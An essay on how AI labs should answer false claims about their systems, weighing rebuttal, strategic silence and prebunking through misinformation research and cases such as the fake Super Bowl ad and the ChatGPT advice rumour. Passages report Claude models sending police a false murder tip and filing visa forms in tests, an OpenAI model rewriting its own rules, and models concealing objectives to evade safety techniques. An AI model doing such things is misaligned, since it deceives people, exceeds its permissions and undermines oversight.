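# Whether AI Labs Should Rebut, Ignore or Prebunk False Claims About Their Own Systems

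## False claims about AI systems and the ways a lab can respond

A small number of companies, known in the field as labs, develop the most advanced AI models. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Hundreds of millions of people use their products, and some of what people say about them is false. For example, someone forges a screenshot, people repost a joke about a future feature without the label marking it as a joke, or they exaggerate a safety test more with each retelling. The lab then has to decide what to do, usually quickly and without knowing who started the claim or how far it will spread.

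An AI lab can rebut a false claim about its systems by publishing a correction after the claim has begun to circulate, which researchers mostly call debunking. It can also deliberately stay silent to avoid giving the claim a larger audience. This is called strategic silence, a term from journalism, and the Media Manipulation Casebook's *Strategic silence* gives the example of newsrooms choosing not to report on suicide. Or the lab can prebunk the claim by warning people in advance about the claim itself or the manipulation technique behind it. Prebunking is based on inoculation theory, a psychological theory modelled on vaccination, which holds that people who meet a weakened false argument together with its refutation become more resistant to the full-strength version. For example, according to *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook et al., 2020), a guide by 22 researchers, people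 who learn how the tobacco industry used "fake experts" to stage a scientific debate about smoking become harder to persuade when someone uses the same trick about climate change.

OpenAI chose rebuttal in February 2026, when people spread made-up headlines on X before the Super Bowl about last-minute changes to the company's advertisement. One post pointed to a supposed story in the trade publication Ad Age. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called a Reddit post "fake news", and that its marketing chief, Kate Rouch, wrote of a "fake headline and entire fake website". The Ad Age reporter whose byline was on the story said she had not written it.

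A video of the actor Alexander Skarsgård with earbuds and a shiny orb also circulated with the false claim that it was a leaked OpenAI ad for a hardware device. According to Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026), the actor's press representative confirmed that the footage was real and showed him, while an OpenAI spokesperson said the video had no connection to the company. It remained unclear who made the video.

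It is hard to say whether the rebuttals did any good. They gave journalists something to quote, but the resulting articles probably also brought the hoax to some readers who would otherwise have missed it.

### Misinformation, denial and refutation

Lewandowsky and colleagues define misinformation as false information that people spread, whether or not they mean to mislead. Disinformation is misinformation that people spread in order to mislead. They also count half-truths, which are technically true but misleading, as misinformation, and many disputes about AI systems concern half-truths.

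Intent to deceive is often hard to establish. In May 2026 an account on X posted that OpenAI would let users "securely connect" ChatGPT to their DNA and modify parts of their bodies. The account's profile described its posts as parody and fake stories, so its owner was not really lying, but anyone who shared the post in earnest was still spreading misinformation. Thompson had to treat the post as a factual claim and answer it in a fact-check for the site Lead Stories, *OpenAI Has NOT Announced Plans To Let Users 'Securely Connect' ChatGPT*.

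A denial only tells people that a claim is false, while a refutation also gives the evidence, and a good one explains what is true instead. Psychologists make the same distinction between retractions and refutations. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that refutations are more effective than retractions, and that longer, more detailed refutations apparently work better than single sentences. Rouch's post about the fake website was close to a bare denial. The reporter's statement that she had not written the story turned the answer into something like a refutation, because it gave readers a fact about the page's origin.

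OpenAI could not do the same for the Skarsgård video. Unless a company finds the real maker, it can only deny involvement. Labs face this problem repeatedly because rumours often claim they have a plan, a motive or a secret, and no document shows that they don't.

### Why false claims linger

Two psychological effects explain why a correction may fail to undo the damage. One is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge a statement truer because one has heard it before. For example, many people half believe that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years. Few of them have seen evidence for it, but they have heard it many times since childhood. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that repetition makes people more inclined to believe a claim even when it is blatantly false or comes from a source they know to be unreliable. This suggests that a parody label in an account's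 profile protects readers less than one might hope.

The continued influence effect is the tendency to keep relying on a false claim after a credible correction. In an example from Lewandowsky and colleagues, someone hears that a relative got food poisoning at a restaurant, and later learns that this was wrong. The person accepts and remembers the correction but still avoids the restaurant. Researchers have replicated the effect many times, and *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) takes it as the starting point for new experiments. Because of this effect, a refutation should offer an alternative explanation. A bare retraction leaves a gap in the story, which people tend to fill with the old explanation. Learning that a stomach virus made the relative ill would fill that gap.

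Illusory truth gives a lab a reason to avoid repeating a false claim, even to correct it, but continued influence gives it a reason to act early. Once people believe a claim, a correction may not fully change their behaviour, even if they accept it completely. For example, someone who knows that a story about a chatbot was false may still be wary of the chatbot. A survey that asks people whether they believe the story would miss this.

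### Kinds of false claim

False claims about labs fall roughly into six kinds.

- A forged artefact is a document, web page or screenshot that someone has fabricated, such as the fake Ad Age story or a forged ban notice made to look as if it came from Anthropic.
- A misread document is real, but people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In autumn 2025 many social media users took an update to OpenAI's usage policy for a ban on health and legal advice, according to Fact Crescendo's *ChatGPT Did Not Stop Giving Health or Legal Advice* (2025).
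- An exaggerated finding or cost has something true at its core and inflates it, as with some of the figures people quote for the water a chatbot uses to answer one question.
- A rumour about company plans concerns something the lab is supposedly about to do, like the DNA feature.
- A covert campaign spreads a claim while hiding who is behind it. Lawler (2026), in *OpenAI’s supposedly ‘leaked’ Super Bowl ad*, reported that the people behind the Skarsgård hoax had offered payment for promotion. A China-linked campaign belongs here too.
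- The last kind flatters the company or understates a risk. A post claiming that some model never makes mistakes would be a plain case.

That last kind is easy to overlook, because the company it concerns has little reason to complain. It is also the hardest to distinguish from a choice of emphasis. In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its public share sale. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". That criticism concerns tone and proportion, and it could be right even if every sentence in the filing is true. Readers could still be misled into thinking the technology is safer than its makers believe, just as an exaggerated scare could mislead them into thinking it is more dangerous.

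These kinds of false claim overlap. The Super Bowl episode alone involved a forged page, a rumour about company plans and an attempt to pay for promotion. Sorting them is useful mainly because each kind needs different evidence. A misread document is usually public, so anyone can quote it. Rebutting an inflated cost takes measurements. In a covert campaign, the claim may matter less than who is paying for it. If a claim flatters a lab, somebody else will most likely have to correct it.

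### What makes a lab an unusual corrector

When a lab corrects a myth about its chatbot, it is talking about itself, whereas a public health agency that corrects a vaccine myth is mostly talking about somebody else's product. This difference complicates any advice written for ordinary fact-checkers in three ways.

A lab often holds the only decisive evidence about its own systems. The DNA story was an exception. Thompson searched OpenAI's newsroom account on X for "DNA", looked through the 36 most recent articles in the company's online newsroom, found nothing, and needed no statement from OpenAI. In most disputes, outsiders can't look up what a model did during an internal test, or whether engineers changed its behaviour when lawyers changed the terms of use, but the lab has the logs. Even damaging facts tend to come from the lab. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder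 tip to police*, traced the news that Claude models had sent police a false tip and filed visa forms during tests to a report by Anthropic.

A lab may hold the evidence about its own systems without fully understanding it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors it could lose visibility into its own operations as it relies more on Claude for work such as software engineering. The company also wrote that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are (roughly, how well they pursue what their developers intend) "may decline as a result". A confident claim that a model would never do something therefore deserves more caution than a denial about who made a video.

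The lab also has a commercial interest in how it answers false claims. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed for an initial public offering and intended to list its shares on the Nasdaq. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models could develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that the resulting safety incidents or "reputational harm" could damage the business. In August 2026, Gizmodo, relaying a CNBC report, described public hostility as a "key risk factor" that the prospectus was expected to spell out. A correction that calms the public is therefore worth money to the lab whether or not it is accurate, and readers know this.

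Rivalry between labs makes rebuttals harder to judge. In the same weeks as the forged headlines, Anthropic ran satirical ads with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude", while OpenAI was testing ads in ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "clearly dishonest", and Rouch told Marketing Brew that they were "untrue". Rouch was therefore disputing a competitor's joke, which was largely a matter of interpretation, while also exposing a forged website that anybody could check. A casual reader had little way to tell the two kinds of complaint apart.

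The third complication is that labs publish alarming findings about their own models, and the findings are true. Police criticised Anthropic over the false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Euronews' *Claude AI sent US police a false murder tip, authorities say* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI published a report in which one of its models had rewritten its instructions. *New OpenAI Report Reveals AI Model Rewrote Its Own Rules* (Italiano, 2026), on the entertainment site BroBible, put the model's declared loyalty to the natural world over human civilization in the headline. The headline left out the setting, but OpenAI itself had reported the event. Labs also routinely report such results in system cards, which set out a model's test results, risks and safeguards at release.

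As a result, people cannot sort true from false by asking whether a story sounds absurd. A chatbot sending the police a bogus murder tip sounds about as likely as a chatbot connecting to your DNA, and only one of these stories is invented. Share prospectuses are not a reliable guide either. Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risk factors, by Ortutay's count, and wrote of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies selling shares have to disclose risks to investors, so the length by itself is weak evidence of candour. Nolan thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public, while Mowshowitz read the same filing as playing the danger down. A lab that dismissed every frightening story would eventually dismiss one of its own findings.

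### Where the three positions part

Lewandowsky and colleagues offer a chart for choosing a response. If a false claim is already out and has gained traction, they advise debunking it often and properly. If hardly anyone has heard of it, they advise monitoring it and holding the correction back. If the claim is only expected, they advise setting the agenda with accurate information that doesn't mention the myth while the terms of the debate are still open, and prebunking if those terms are fixed. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026), a campaign that took up public worries such as whether AI makes the world more dangerous, comes close to the agenda-setting option because it didn't warn people about any particular falsehood.

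The chart gives sensible general advice, but that advice is based on the assumption that the claim is a myth, and the chart has no branch for cases where the one correcting the claim is also its subject. Defenders of rebuttal, silence and prebunking disagree on four questions, and the chart covers only some of them.

A correction might spread a false claim to people who had never heard it, or make the claim feel truer by repeating it. The argument for silence depends heavily on this risk. Lewandowsky and colleagues think the harm is small, even when the correction introduces a myth that is new to the reader, but they see no point in correcting myths that nobody has heard of.

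Lewandowsky and colleagues note that a corrector's perceived trustworthiness may matter more than its perceived expertise. This is a problem for labs, which have the expertise but also an obvious stake in the outcome. If people discount what a lab says about itself, rebuttal and prebunking both become less effective, and outsiders who lack the evidence may have to correct false claims instead.

The best response also depends on how often the disputed claim is wholly false. If a lab flatly denies a claim that is one-third right, it replaces one error with another. Silence adds no new error, but it leaves the false two-thirds uncorrected.

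Timing raises the questions of whether a lab can act before a false claim spreads and whether prebunking works as well in everyday life as in experiments. Lewandowsky and colleagues prefer preventing false beliefs to correcting them. However, *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that refuting misinformation afterward appears to work better than warning people beforehand. The two positions may be compatible, because inoculation includes an advance refutation as well as a warning. But a lab seldom knows which forged screenshot will appear next, so a general warning may be all it can offer beforehand.

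## The case for public rebuttal

When a lab stays quiet about a false claim, other people keep repeating it. Repetition alone makes a claim seem truer, so a week of unanswered posts probably leaves it with more believers than it had at the start. Lewandowsky and colleagues also describe a "spiral of silence", in which people who know a claim is wrong see nobody objecting and stay quiet too, so a misinformed minority does most of the talking. Someone has to object first, and if the claim is about ChatGPT, OpenAI is the obvious candidate.

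Corrections also tend to work, at least partly. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that corrections can make people less willing to spend money on dubious health products and less likely to share misleading content. People who watch someone else receive a correction on social media can also come away with more accurate views. When a lab replies under a viral post, the person who wrote it may never change their mind, but most of the people reading the exchange have no stake in it. A correction may also spread the claim to people who had never heard it, though experiments on this risk are mostly reassuring.

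Labs also have reason to answer because they often hold the only decisive evidence. If a lab doesn't answer a reporter's questions, the article will say so, and many readers will take that as a hint that the story is true. Readers may discount what a lab says in its own defence, but fact-checkers can still test it.

Lewandowsky and colleagues concede that a correction keeps the conversation on terms somebody else chose. They think it may be better to pick one's own subject, such as how safe and successful a vaccine is. If OpenAI denies that ChatGPT refuses legal questions, people are still talking about what ChatGPT refuses. But this drawback seems small once a rumour is popular, since people are talking about it anyway.

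### What a good correction contains

Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend four steps: state the fact, warn that a myth is coming and mention it once, explain how the myth misleads, and state the fact again.

A rebuttal should state the fact first, so that the corrector frames the issue. The fact should be as prominent as the falsehood was, which usually means putting it in the headline. It should also explain whatever the myth seemed to explain, without being more complicated than the myth. This is hard when the truth is messy, so in that case Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest starting with why the myth is wrong and giving the facts afterwards.

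The warning puts readers on guard before they see the false claim. Repeating the claim once, directly before the correction, helps people change their minds because they need to notice that the new information conflicts with what they believed. Further repetitions only make the claim more familiar.

The explanation should cover why people believed the claim, how we now know it is wrong, and why the alternative is right. People given this much detail are less likely to return to their old belief. If the myth depends on a bad argument, pointing out the flaw also helps, because readers may then recognise it elsewhere. Lewandowsky and colleagues give the example of the argument that present climate change must be natural because the climate has always changed naturally. By the same reasoning, a detective could conclude that a murder victim died of natural causes because people have done so before.

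The correction also ends with the fact, so that people process it last. Even then the effect wears off, and the corrector should expect to repeat the correction.

A company's reply on social media rarely completes all four steps. They take time, and the corrector has to know why people believed the claim, which a lab may not have worked out on the evening a rumour takes off. Adding content doesn't always help, either. In *Direct Denial or Positive-Negative Rumor Rebuttal*, an online experiment, a direct rebuttal made a rumour significantly less credible than no rebuttal did, while a "positive-negative" rebuttal, apparently one that presents both sides, had no significant effect. This is some evidence against adding material to a correction for the sake of balance. It doesn't prove that the direct version was better, because one result can reach significance and another miss it when the true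 difference between them is small.

### Denial, refutation and attacking the source

*Effective strategies for responding to rumors about risks* (Paek and Hove, 2019) reports the most useful experiment for a lab deciding how to word its response. The researchers showed each of 942 South Korean adults one rumour about radiation-contaminated food and one government response. The response was a refutation, a plain denial or an attack on whoever had spread the rumour. The rumour was either a "bogie" rumour, which plays on a feared outcome, or a "wedge" rumour, which sets rival groups against each other.

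All three responses significantly reduced belief in the rumour. Only the refutation significantly reduced people's intention to pass it on, and this advantage did not depend on the type of rumour.

So a bare denial can change what people believe without making them less willing to spread the claim. People often share rumours they half doubt, to warn a friend just in case or because the story is entertaining. A refutation might work better because it gives them something else to pass on, or because they would be more embarrassed to share a claim after seeing the evidence against it. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

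Refutation also produced the most trust in a companion paper, *Mediating and Moderating Roles of Trust in Government* (Paek and Hove, 2019). Among 915 adults who read a false rumour about contaminated seafood, those who read the refutation trusted the government's response most. Attacking the source lowered that trust, but only among people who already had little trust in the government. Trust in the response helped explain how willing people were to spread the rumour or act on it. The two papers are so close in subject and date that they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

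A lab should probably worry about the result on attacks. The people most inclined to believe a bad story about an AI company are presumably those who already distrust AI companies, so an attack would do the most harm with the audience the lab most needs to reach. However, Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend discrediting sources of disinformation that have vested interests. The two may be compatible, because a fact-checker who shows that someone paid for a rumour gives readers information, whereas a government that insults its critics mostly looks defensive. A lab is closer to the government's position, but it can still publish evidence about where a claim came from.

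The Korean results have several limits. They concern a government rather than a company, and the researchers asked people what they intended to share instead of counting what they shared. Everyone in the experiment also saw the response, whereas many people outside it see only the rumour.

Data from outside the laboratory are less consistent. In *COVID-19–Related Rumor Content, Transmission, and Clarification Strategies in China*, researchers counted media reports on four rumours before and after the authorities corrected them. The share of reports spreading the rumour that a herbal remedy called Shuanghuanglian could prevent infection fell from 80.2% to 12.5%. The share also fell for two other rumours, from 94.1% to 23.9% and from 14.0% to 7.9%, but it rose for the fourth, from 10.8% to 60.5%.

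Even the successes look less impressive in absolute numbers. Reports spreading the Shuanghuanglian rumour rose from 534 to 5,685, and their share fell only because total coverage grew much faster. Readers' comments were also more often negative under articles giving the correct information than under those spreading the rumour. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of this the corrections caused.

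### The rumour that ChatGPT had stopped giving legal and health advice

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI merged three sets of usage rules into one. The merged rules forbade "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. On 3 November the news outlet Nexta reported this as a new restriction. According to PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded*, other outlets repeated the story the same day without checking the policy.

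The prediction market Kalshi posted on X that ChatGPT would no longer provide health or legal advice. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, replied that this was "not true", that there was no new change to the terms and that the model's behaviour had not changed. He added that ChatGPT "has never been a substitute for professional advice" but would continue to help people understand legal and health information. Kalshi deleted its post.

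The rumour combined two claims. The first, that ChatGPT had stopped answering legal and medical questions, was false. Two weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked. The second, that the rule was new, was wrong in substance, though the wording had changed. David McSweeney, a search-engine consultant, found an archived version from March 2025, and PPC Land described its restrictions as identical. That slightly overstates the similarity. KnowTechie quoted the older text, which covered "tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice", and The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* noted that older versions did not mention licensing.

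OpenAI had also published the new wording weeks before it took effect. A printout of its *Usage policies* (2025) dated 3 October contains the clause and gives 29 October as its effective date. Hardly anyone seems to have noticed for a month.

The rule also applied to users, while the rumour was about the model. McSweeney read the clause as telling people not to rely on ChatGPT's answers when advising others. OpenAI has since moved towards that reading, and the version of its *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect in November 2026 forbids "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind without a professional. Had the clause been worded that way in 2025, the rumour would have had much less basis.

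Was Singhal's reply a denial or a refutation? It falls somewhere in between, and closer to a denial. He did say what was true instead, which a bare "fake news" would not have done. But he offered no evidence, and he didn't explain how so many people had come to misread the policy. McSweeney supplied both, with nothing more than a web archive. A reply that followed the four steps might have run like this:

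> ChatGPT still answers legal and health questions. A viral post claims that it has stopped. The post misreads a rule for people who use ChatGPT to advise others. Our policies already had a similar rule in March, as this archived copy shows. You can still ask ChatGPT to explain a contract or a diagnosis.

That takes under 60 words, though it assumes McSweeney understood the clause correctly. OpenAI may have had reasons not to go into detail. It didn't respond when Bloomberg Government asked about the clause's intent. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in the same article, thought OpenAI wanted to shift responsibility onto users. A full explanation would have had to address that, and might have made the post less reassuring.

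The episode also shows why a lab's own testimony matters. According to Fact Crescendo, many posts included screenshots of supposedly blocked queries. On Reddit, some users said ChatGPT had refused their questions, while others got normal answers. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so a screenshot of either a refusal or an answer proves very little. Only OpenAI could say whether it had changed the model. Singhal did, but outsiders had to take his word for it.

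The effect of the reply is harder to judge. Kalshi's deletion is a good sign, but it doesn't show how many people had already seen the post or whether they ever heard it was wrong. Singhal's words gave fact-checkers and reporters a quotation. By 6 November, Storyboard18 had put the denial in the headline of *OpenAI debunks 'ban' on ChatGPT health and legal advice* (2025), roughly where Lewandowsky and colleagues would want a correction to go. McSweeney's evidence probably mattered too. Pedro Dias, a search specialist who had shared the story, deleted his post and wrote that it seemed to be "just a rewording".

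But the claim persisted elsewhere. On the evening of 3 November, Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice*, on the legal news service Law360, that individuals could not use OpenAI's products to provide "any legal or medical advice", omitting the word "tailored" and the exception for professionals. Three days later the rumour was still circulating on Facebook and Instagram. In mid-December the law firm KJK was still describing a ban in *OpenAI Bans Personalized Professional Advice* (2025). KJK's version was milder than Kalshi's, because it concerned personalised advice and acknowledged that ChatGPT could explain concepts, but a client reading it could easily conclude that the chatbot would refuse to discuss their case.

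McSweeney noticed that another chatbot, xAI's Grok, at first confirmed the reports and changed its answer only when he gave it more context. This is a small but fairly new reason for labs to answer false claims quickly. People now ask chatbots whether a story is true, and a chatbot that searches the web while only the false version is online will probably repeat it.

Nobody seems to have surveyed people's beliefs before and after Singhal's reply, so we can't separate its effect from that of McSweeney's evidence or of people trying ChatGPT themselves. The rumour might have faded within a week anyway. From the record, I think the reply probably helped with journalists and did little for people who never read a follow-up.

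### A flat denial and a long statement

The supposedly leaked OpenAI device ad of February 2026 was made up. According to Particle's *OpenAI Denounces Viral 'Leaked' Super Bowl Device Ad as Fake*, someone with a newly created Reddit account claimed that OpenAI had shelved the ad. Brockman called it "fake news" and a company spokesperson, Lindsay McCallum Rémy, called it "totally fake", but neither offered evidence.

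A flat denial was probably enough here. The claim was entirely false, there was no document to interpret, and other people soon produced evidence. The tech reporter Max Weinbach shared an email offering $1,146.12 for promoting the story. That email did more to refute the story than anything Brockman wrote, because it showed that somebody was paying to spread it.

The hoax was also awkward to disprove directly. OpenAI's real Super Bowl ad promoted Codex, its coding agent, but the company could still have shelved a different ad. OpenAI was also developing hardware with the designer Jony Ive and had not announced the details. "Totally fake" was accurate about the ad, but a hurried reader could have taken it to mean that no device existed. One more sentence would have prevented this misreading, but a company with an unannounced product has an obvious reason not to write it.

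On 21 October 2025, Anthropic published a long statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a series of charges against the company one by one. David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, had accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would hold back its smaller competitors. Other critics had called its models politically biased or described the company as hostile to the Trump administration.

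Much of the statement counts as refutation because readers can check it. Amodei answered the charge of hostility by pointing to a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million and to Anthropic's public praise for much of the administration's AI Action Plan. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but this was not a fringe position, since the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. He answered the charge of holding back small companies by noting that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He answered the charge of bias by citing outside studies, including one from the conservative Manhattan Institute, and conceded that no model is perfectly balanced in every answer.

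Amodei also avoided attacking his accusers, the tactic that did worst in South Korea. His statement opened with what Anthropic stands for and then answered the accusations.

The statement's weakness is that the main accusation was about motive. An exemption for small companies is decent evidence that a law won't crush start-ups, but a company could support such a law and still hope to gain from it. Vote counts and contracts can't show why Anthropic warns people about AI, so a sceptic could accept every fact in the statement and still agree with Sacks.

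Length is also a problem. Amodei took several pages to answer a one-sentence accusation from Sacks, and most people who saw the accusation will never have read the reply. The statement probably served journalists, officials and customers better, since they had a reason to look up particular points. For a wider audience, a short reply citing the exemption for small companies would have worked better, because the exemption answers the claim about start-ups in one line and anyone can check it in the law.

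## The case for silence

The argument for silence starts from the fact that a lab's reply can reach far more people than the false claim would have reached by itself. When OpenAI's president called a Reddit post "fake news" in February 2026, for example, he was answering a newly created account. Many false claims also fade without a rebuttal. Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, observes that many influence operations, meaning covert attempts to sway public debate, never spread beyond the platforms where they began.

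Newspaper editors had to weigh the same problem long before AI companies existed, and most of the theory comes from them.

### Klan rallies and suicide reports

The media scholars Joan Donovan and danah boyd define strategic silence as using editorial discretion for the public good. In *Stop the Presses?*, they build their argument on two American cases in which news coverage can itself do harm: white violence and suicide.

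In 1921 the New York World ran a three-week investigation of the Ku Klux Klan that included a picture of the Klan's secret membership form. Thousands of readers tore out the form and joined, according to a historian cited in Nieman Reports' *When you see me on the news, you’ll know who I am*. Black, Catholic and Jewish newspapers were more careful. The black press called its policy "dignified silence", boyd and Donovan write in a Guardian opinion article excerpted in Hot Air's *The case for quarantining extremist ideas* (2018). The silence was partial, because the black press still covered the Klan's embarrassments, such as cancelled parades and resignations.

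In the 1960s Jewish organisations urged editors to "quarantine" the American Nazi Party. According to boyd and Donovan, the party recruited more members where local papers covered its revival than where Jewish groups had persuaded them not to. That comparison is about as close to a test as there is in this history, but towns with well-organised Jewish groups may have been poor recruiting grounds anyway.

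Research on suicide coverage is more systematic. Suicides tend to rise after prominent news stories about a suicide, a pattern known as the Werther effect. The epidemiologist Madeline Gould found more suicides in communities where papers had put such stories on the front page, used the word "suicide" in the headline, printed photographs of the dead person or described the act in detail. Poynter (2018), which trains journalists, stressed that this association doesn't prove cause.

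The guidance based on this research is mostly about how to cover a suicide, and it leaves reporters free to cover it. The American Association of Suicidology's *Suicide reporting recommendations* are "not intended to limit press freedom". So the precedent supports leaving out harmful details more than it supports saying nothing.

In both cases publicity causes the damage, and some false claims about AI labs fit that pattern better than others. Whoever was paying people to promote the fake OpenAI ad wanted attention, and every response supplied some. The outlets that misread OpenAI's usage policy apparently just made a mistake, so silence would have denied nobody a reward and would have left the mistake uncorrected.

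### From strategic silence to strategic amplification

Donovan and boyd later gave up the term "strategic silence", partly because journalists hated it. In *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*, a talk to the Online News Association, boyd (2018) recalled that however hard they stressed "strategic", people in the news business heard an instruction to be silent. One newspaper publisher told her that the Pentagon regularly asks him not to publish things, and that his job is to make sure the public hears what it needs to hear. She agreed, but replied that he takes enormous care over those stories, and that editors should take similar care over stories that manipulators want them to run.

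Editors have also lost much of the control they once had over what the public knew. Social media platforms now circulate news beside everybody else's posts, and manipulators can exploit search engines and recommendation algorithms. In a passage quoted by the American Press Institute, Donovan and boyd wrote that the media's ability to use this control to balance public interest against public harm "has come undone".

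One of boyd's own examples shows how silence fails when only some people keep it. In 2010 the Florida pastor Terry Jones threatened to burn a Qur'an. Major news organisations mostly ignored him at first, but bloggers and smaller outlets didn't, and he used their coverage to pressure the larger ones into covering him. He called off the burning, coverage faded, and in March 2011 he burned a Qur'an after all. At least 12 people died in the protests that followed in Afghanistan.

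Media Manipulation Casebook's *Strategic amplification* defines the replacement term as best practices for responsible news content and for the algorithms that spread it. An editor who follows it decides what to amplify as well as what to leave out.

For a lab, the most useful part of the idea is that denying a claim can lead people to search for it. Conspiracy theorists coined the phrase "crisis actors" to claim that the witnesses to mass shootings were performers. According to boyd, they wanted journalists to deny it, because people who distrust the news would then look the phrase up and find pages that conspiracy theorists had written. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft Bing calls a search term with no good results a "data void". Similarly, after a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto in 2018, the news named the obscure misogynistic subculture he belonged to, and searches for it rose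 20-fold in a day, according to Nieman Reports.

These figures measure curiosity, and some of the people searching were surely appalled by what they found. Still, a lab that repeats a rumour's catchphrase when denying it may prompt readers to search for the phrase. It would do better to describe the claim in ordinary words and have an accurate page ready for anyone who looks. This is compatible with the advice from Lewandowsky and colleagues to mention a myth once, since a writer can do that without repeating its slogan.

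### The tipping point

Journalists still need some way to decide when to stop ignoring a story. For *The Oxygen of Amplification*, Phillips (2018) interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media, mainly about coverage of trolls, conspiracy theorists and white nationalists around the 2016 US election. Reporters worried that their coverage had made these groups bigger. One, Ashley Feinberg, said that "we have built the world they told us existed". But just as many worried about staying quiet, because a worse-informed reporter might cover the story first or the public might miss a chance to learn.

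Phillips recommends asking whether a story has spread beyond the community it concerns, whether covering it would do the public any good, and whether it could hurt somebody. For outright falsehoods, one of her interviewees also asked whether readers could learn or do anything useful as a result. Another question was whether dislodging the falsehood in some places was worth the risk of entrenching it in others. If every answer is no, the reporter should leave the story alone for now.

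First Draft, a non-profit that trained journalists to handle misinformation until it closed in 2022, taught newsrooms to judge a claim's spread by its "tipping point". Kwan (2019), in *Responsible Reporting in an Age of Information Disorder*, places this roughly where a claim leaves its niche community and crosses to another platform, or starts moving fast on one. Reporting on the claim earlier may spread it, and waiting much longer may let it get out of control. A false accusation with five shares is less newsworthy than one with 5,000, however outrageous it is.

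First Draft applied the rule during the 2019 British election to an invented story that Jo Swinson, the Liberal Democrat leader, shot squirrels with a slingshot. According to Kwan's *Responsible reporting on disinformation*, the staff spotted the story on 2 November in a tweet with almost 1,000 shares and decided to wait. Three days later, a fake news article appeared on the blogging site Medium. By mid-month, pro-Brexit Facebook groups had shared it nearly 4,000 times, but First Draft still held back because the groups were mostly partisan. On 19 November, the radio station LBC asked Swinson about the squirrels. First Draft then published, since the story had reached a mainstream audience and Swinson had addressed it.

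A lab facing a rumour is in Swinson's position rather than First Draft's. Kwan lists a prominent figure addressing a story as one sign that it has tipped, so if OpenAI's chief executive answers a rumour, his answer can cause it to tip. Reporters who were holding back then have a reason to write about it. A lab can reduce this risk by preparing an answer and giving it only to people who ask, as Swinson did.

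*How can journalists stop providing oxygen to trolls and extremists?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2018) objects that these tests are subjective. It is unclear, for example, whether a story has tipped when one or two obscure blogs pick it up. Numbers don't settle the question either, because people can manipulate them. The article cites a complaint that conspiracy theorists and teenagers promoting a pop singer can both easily game "trending".

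### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo, who now investigates influence operations at OpenAI, designed a more precise, six-category scale for measuring spread. He made it for researchers tracking covert campaigns as they happen, who can see where a campaign's content has travelled but usually can't tell whether the campaign is changing anyone's mind. The scale records whether a claim has moved between communities, between platforms and out of social media altogether.

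- In Category One, a claim stays in one community on one platform. In 2017 a network of Polish Twitter accounts accused political protesters of faking their grassroots support. It produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and fell silent within a couple of hours.
- In Category Two, a claim either reaches new communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without catching on. A pro-Chinese spam network called Spamouflage Dragon ran hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but all the reactions to its posts came from its own accounts.
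- In Category Three, a claim spreads through several communities on several platforms, but the mainstream media haven't reported it. The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory passed through this stage on its way from the message board 4chan to the news.
- In Category Four, mainstream media pick up the claim. An Iranian operation built a fake website with a false story about Qatar's World Cup preparations, and Reuters briefly reported it.
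- In Category Five, a celebrity or politician repeats the claim. The actor Woody Harrelson, for example, shared the false idea that 5G phone networks might be making COVID-19 worse.
- In Category Six, a claim leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence. The 5G theories got this far when arsonists in Britain attacked phone masts.

A claim can also fall back down the scale. Nimmo writes that the scale works for ordinary misinformation as well as covert campaigns, so a lab could use it for a rumour nobody planned.

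Nimmo doesn't tell companies exactly when to reply, but he calls a timely exposure or other response "crucial" in Category Three, the last stage before a story reaches traditional media. In an endnote he warns that even hostile comment can help an operation by introducing it to a new audience, and says that ISIS owed much of its reputation for online skill to articles attacking it. These points suggest that a lab should watch a claim in Categories One and Two and answer it from Category Three upwards. The fake Super Bowl story seems to have been on both Reddit and X by the time OpenAI answered, so the company's timing was reasonable by this standard.

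Nimmo says that most operations either stay below Category Three or move through it quickly into Category Four, because a story that spreads across platforms attracts technology reporters. Rumours about AI labs probably move even faster, since many of those reporters already follow the companies. A lab that waits until Category Three to investigate a claim will often be too late, so it has to check claims while it is still silent.

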